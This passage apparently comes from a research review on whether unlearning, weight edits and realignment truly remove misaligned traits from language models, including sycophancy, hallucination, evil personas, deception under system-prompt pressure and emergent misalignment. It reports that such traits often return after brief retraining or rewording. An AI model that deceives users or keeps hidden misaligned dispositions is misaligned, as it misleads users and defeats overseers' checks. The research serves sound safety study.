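$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[1 - \cos(P h_i^t,\, P h_i^c)\big], \qquad P = I - \hat v \hat v^{\top}$$

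The full loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{erase}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}}$, where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the anchor.

For example, suppose $\hat v$ = (1, 0, 0), the persona activation is (6, 3, 4), the counterpart activation is (2, 4, 3) and the margin is 1. The erase loss is 6 − 2 + 1 = 5, and it reaches zero when the persona activation's first coordinate falls to 1. The anchor loss compares the remaining coordinates, (3, 4) and (4, 3). Their cosine similarity is 24/25, so the loss is 1 − 0.96 = 0.04.

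Both losses seem necessary. In a test on flattery in Gemma-4-12B, forgetting reached 18.3 with the erase loss alone, 14.9 with the anchor loss alone and 59.2 with both. Lowering one persona direction on its own therefore removed little of the flattery, which suggests that the behaviour also depended on other parts of the activation.

The layer matters too, and Li and colleagues chose it partly by steering. In Llama-3.1-8B, they chose layers between 14 and 20 of 32. Hallucination in Gemma-4-12B is another case of a property that is easy to read from the activations but hard to control through them. The direction at the chosen layer separated persona prompts from counterpart prompts perfectly, but steering there reduced the trait by only 1.5 points out of 100.

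### Results and costs

The table shows target forgetting before and after PACE in the three models where Li and colleagues updated all the weights.

| Persona | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | 3.6 → 100 | 0.5 → 79.6 | 0.2 → 77.9 |
| Hallucinating | 13.1 → 93.6 | 5.2 → 94.2 | 7.9 → 75.5 |
| Impolite | 3.7 → 100 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 100 |
| Apathetic | 41.2 → 100 | 21.5 → 100 | 33.4 → 100 |
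| Evil | 64.1 → 100 | 83.4 → 97.6 | 26.9 → 97.8 |

PACE had the highest forgetting score in every case except the evil persona in Qwen, where the original model already resisted the instruction most of the time. In three larger models, edited with LoRA, the scores ranged from 52.8 for flattery in Gemma-4-31B to 100. All these results come from one training seed.

An answer can also get a perfect score for forgetting and still be unhelpful. One user asked whether to empty an emergency fund to pay a medical bill or negotiate a payment plan. The original Llama, instructed to be rude, sighed at the user and then gave advice. The edited model politely said that it couldn't give personalised financial or medical advice and offered general guidance. Its answer scored 100 for forgetting but 50 for quality, while the rude answer scored 75 for quality.

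Across the 15 cases in the table, the change in general utility ranged from a gain of 0.8 points to a loss of 5.7. Scores on some individual benchmarks fell further. Removing impoliteness lowered Gemma's score on a test of general knowledge by 13.9 points and Llama's score on following instructions by 10.5. Removing hallucination lowered response quality from 65 to 56 in Llama and from 80 to 68 in Gemma. Among the larger models, Gemma-4-31B lost about 13 points of general utility when apathy was removed.

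### Asking again

Li and colleagues then tried harder to bring the personas back in Llama-3.1-8B. They gave another model, which could see Llama's earlier replies, five attempts to reword the text around each question. They scored only the answer that showed the persona most strongly. The forgetting score fell from 99.5 to 75.5 for flattery and from 90.5 to 70.5 for hallucination, but stayed above 90 for the other three personas.

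Counting only the worst of five answers lowers the score even if the rewording has no effect. But if one answer in 200 were fully flattering, five independent attempts would lower the score only to about 97.5. Most of the drop for flattery must therefore come from the rewording, so an ordinary user could still elicit some of the trait after PACE.

The edit held up better in other tests. Over five turns of conversation, forgetting stayed at 94.5 or above for flattery and 86.5 or above for hallucination. They tested translated prompts only on the impolite persona, which didn't return in Chinese, French, Spanish or German. Forgetting was at least 95 for all five personas on newly written questions and instructions that they hadn't used to choose any settings.

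However, these personas came from prompts, not fine-tuning. The original Llama flattered users when told to, so PACE may partly have taught it to ignore such instructions. A model fine-tuned to flatter needs no instruction, and its flattery could depend on different changes in the weights. Li and colleagues also left retraining the edited models to future work. Their results show that PACE makes a persona hard to call up with a prompt, but not that the weights no longer support it.

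### When an edit teaches a model to ignore its instructions

Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, encountered the problem of ignored instructions. They studied two reasoning models with 32 billion parameters, QwQ and a version of DeepSeek-R1. Both would answer a factual question correctly under neutral conditions but endorse a user's wrong answer when the system prompt told them to keep the user happy. They classify this as deception because the model asserts something it doesn't otherwise treat as true.

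A natural remedy is to train the model to give its neutral answer under the pressured prompt. This cut deception from 66.6% to 0.7% in QwQ and from 50.4% to 2.5% in the DeepSeek model. But the models also became worse at using their prompts for legitimate purposes. Each kept only 2 of 30 secrets, down from 27 and 28, where a secret might be a surprise that a friend had asked it not to spoil. QwQ followed 75% of ordinary system-prompt instructions, down from 94%. Scores on standard tests of mathematics and general knowledge barely changed, so a developer who relied on them would have missed the damage.

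Tang and Khanna's own method, PACT (unrelated to PACE), adds a short passage to the model's reasoning in which the model notes the pressure and decides not to give in. It also trains on ordinary system-prompt tasks so the model doesn't forget how to do them. Deception fell to 1.0% and 2.5%, and the models kept 28 and 25 of the 30 secrets. These results look like removal, but they no longer do once the models are retrained.

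### Ten steps of retraining

Ten training steps on deceptive answers brought most of the deception back. The percentages come from an automatic check for answers that repeat the user's false claim.

| | QwQ | DeepSeek-R1 version |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.1% | 63.1% |
| After PACT | 2.9% | 6.8% |
| After ten steps on examples used in unlearning | 59.3% | 78.6% |
| After ten steps on examples from other questions | 71.8% | 77.7% |

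To test whether ten examples would make any model deceptive, Tang and Khanna gave the same kind of training to the original models and looked at the questions on which they had not given in to the user. After training, QwQ gave in on 44% of these questions and the DeepSeek model on 31%. Relearning was therefore much easier than learning, as expected if unlearning had left most of the behaviour in the weights. However, the comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the questions on which a model does not give in without any training are likely to be the hardest to change.

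Retraining for 100 steps on honest answers to related questions changed the level of deception little in the tested versions, which did not include PACT. This matters in practice because many people who fine-tune a released model aren't trying to restore its unwanted traits.

Tang and Khanna also found that the models still detected the pressure internally. The edit added an opposing shift in late layers, which a few training steps could cancel. Training against a simulated version of the attack made the change more durable, holding deception to 4.0% and 10.7% after ten steps. In QwQ, this protection reduced the model's attention to its prompt and failed after 25 examples.

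A study of how models unlearn facts may explain why such edits are shallow. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) made Llama-3.1-8B unlearn a set of facts, retrained it on 80% of them and tested it on the other 20%. A standard unlearning method cut accuracy on multiple-choice cybersecurity questions from 57.6% to 28.7%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Retraining raised it to 54.6%. The retraining material was chosen to reveal as little as possible about the test questions, so most of the missing knowledge must have survived in the weights.

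The same test is harder to interpret for traits, because they can spread to new subjects. Training an ordinary model on a few flattering answers about cooking could make it flatter people about their finances. Flattery on new questions is therefore evidence of a hidden trait only if it appears faster or more strongly than in a model that never had the trait and received the same training.

Xiao and colleagues argue that unlearning mostly changes the directions along which activations vary most, and that retraining restores those directions first. Their approximation for the share of the change that retraining reverses along direction $k$ is

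$$\text{recovery}_k \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along that direction, $T$ is the number of retraining steps and $c$ is a constant. If $c\,\sigma_k^2\,T$ is 3 for one direction, retraining reverses 95% of the change there. For a direction with a tenth of the variance, it reverses only 26%. The most durable method they tested on the cybersecurity questions aimed at low-variance directions, and accuracy rose only from 25.9% to 31.6% after retraining.

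This has not been tested on traits. A persona affects answers on many subjects, so its direction could easily be one that varies a lot. If so, the directions easiest to find and edit would also be the easiest to restore.

### What a probe can add

Retraining directly tests what an edit left behind, but it takes a lot of compute. A probe takes less and might also detect what remains. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) trained a probe to distinguish passages that a model had memorised, such as software licences, from similar ones that it had not, then tested the probe on a passage left out of its training. In a small test model, five unlearning methods changed what the model wrote but left the probe's accuracy at 100%.

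That doesn't mean the model could easily recite the text again. When Rupa and Andy removed the probe's direction from one layer of another small model, the model still recited almost as well. The probe could detect memorisation from that direction, but recitation didn't depend on it. A persona probe could have the same weakness, like the one that recognised SafeFirst's model without finding what made it cautious.

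A probe can also make an edit look more successful than it was. Training against a probe's direction sometimes reverses the signal, so a new probe is wrong almost every time. The signal is still present, because reversing the predictions of a probe with 5% accuracy would make it right 95% of the time, but the low accuracy may look like complete erasure. Rupa and Andy therefore recommend reporting the larger of the accuracy and one minus the accuracy, and comparing it with the result for shuffled labels.

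### Three edits that failed

Nadaf tried a more direct approach with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, deleting persona directions from the weights without any further training. If the columns of $U$ are the directions and $W$ is a matrix that writes into the residual stream, the edit is

$$W \leftarrow (I - UU^{\top})\,W$$

Afterwards, that matrix can't add anything along those directions. Nadaf used this operation in three ways and measured how much higher a log-probability the model assigned to misaligned answers than to aligned ones. The edited models didn't generate their own answers, so the evidence covers only the relative probabilities of fixed texts.

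Nadaf tried to remove a bad disposition from the original chat model without removing the model's ability to portray a bad character. The edit deleted a direction for the disposition that was almost entirely distinct from the directions for portrayal. The preference for misaligned answers fell by 0.23, and the preference for in-character answers fell by 0.46. The difference between these drops was within the range of chance, so the experiment gave no evidence that the edit could remove the disposition while preserving that ability.

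Another edit subtracted part of the fine-tuning update from three models that others had trained on bad advice. If $\Delta W$ is the update, the edited weights are

$$W' = W_{\text{original}} + \Delta W - UU^{\top}\Delta W$$

Subtracting all of $\Delta W$ would restore the original model. Subtracting only the persona part was meant to remove the misalignment and keep the rest of what fine-tuning taught. It reduced misalignment no more than it reduced the narrow behaviour, and where the two effects clearly differed, it reduced the narrow behaviour more. The persona part made up only about 0.3% of the update, slightly more than the 0.23% or so expected from twelve random directions out of 5,120.

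Nadaf trained four separate weight updates on bad data from different domains and added them together. Three of the four each raised the probability of misaligned answers more on its own than the combined update did. This suggests that the effects of updates don't simply add up, so subtracting an update may not cleanly remove a trait.

For the remaining edit, Nadaf deleted the persona directions from six matrices in the original model, then tested how easily the trait could return by adding the main persona direction back to the activations at increasing strengths. The preference for misaligned answers rose noticeably at the same strength as in the unedited model, 0.15, and then rose about 21% more steeply. A random direction had almost no effect. When Nadaf extracted the persona directions again from the edited model, about 97% of what they captured lay in the subspace that the edit was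 meant to clear.

The model was not trained after the edit, so its weights could not have relearned the deleted directions. Of the model's 96 matrices that write into the residual stream, 90 could still write along those directions. Injection also adds the direction straight to the residual stream, bypassing the edited matrices. The test therefore shows that later layers still respond to the direction, which is good evidence against complete removal. It is weaker evidence about whether the edit would have helped a misaligned model, since this one had never been misaligned.

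### Only one kind of direction

The three failures are less independent than they may seem, because in each case Nadaf took directions from the activations and deleted the same directions from the weights' outputs. But fine-tuning needn't write along the directions that are useful for reading a persona, as the experiment with the weight gradient had already suggested. Deleting those directions from a few matrices would then leave the model other ways to produce the trait.

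At least two other edits might remove the trait, and Nadaf has tried neither. One is to delete from a finished model the eight directions that Nadaf blocked during training. These directions held 17% of one update, about a hundred times the share expected by chance. The other is to calculate how each weight affects the persona reading and edit the weights that affect it most. This would need one backward pass through the network for each test prompt.

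A better choice of weights might help. Orgad and colleagues reduced broad misalignment by deleting weights that contributed to bad answers. But they deleted the weights before the training that causes misalignment, so their result doesn't show that the same deletion would fix a model that was already misaligned.

### Realignment with harmless examples

The easiest remedy is to fine-tune the model again on good data. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI did this with a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. Fine-tuning on 200 harmless examples, a thirtieth as many as the insecure ones, suppressed the misalignment completely. Even harmless data unrelated to alignment could work.

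In the simplest version of the mixture picture, this would truly remove the trait. In the earlier toy example, the careful adviser would be three times as likely as the reckless one to give each good answer, so four good answers would cancel the four bad ones and return the odds of a reckless adviser to exactly 1 to 49. The reckless adviser would remain in the mixture at its original probability.

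Realigning a model doesn't necessarily reverse the weight changes that produced the trait. The new training adds further changes, which could suppress the trait in ordinary conversations but leave it intact elsewhere. For instance, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues' realigned models could still misbehave when a prompt contained cues from the bad training data. Good scores after realignment are therefore consistent with either removal or suppression.

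*An Emergent Mirage* tested realigned models by training them on bad data again. The models at first seemed to resist relapse, but both this resistance and their rapid recovery depended largely on the length of the good answers. When the researchers matched the lengths, the models went through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. So realigned models, like ordinary ones, are not immune to misalignment.

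There may also be no separate bad persona to remove. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models to recognise their own output, which helped both prevent and reverse emergent misalignment. They also tried training on correct advice, general knowledge and word counting, but only self-recognition consistently prevented misalignment without worsening any of their measures. They conclude that emergent misalignment destabilises the model's good character and doesn't install a coherent bad one. If they are right, a repair should strengthen the default persona rather than search the weights for something to delete.

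Their result is also compatible with the mixture picture, in which strengthening one speaker always weakens the others. A more decisive experiment would retrain a realigned model and the original model on the same bad examples, a few at a time. If the realigned model became misaligned after fewer examples, the earlier training would have left a trace in its weights. If both models needed about the same number, and the triggers from the bad data no longer produced misaligned behavior, we would have good reason to call the trait removed.
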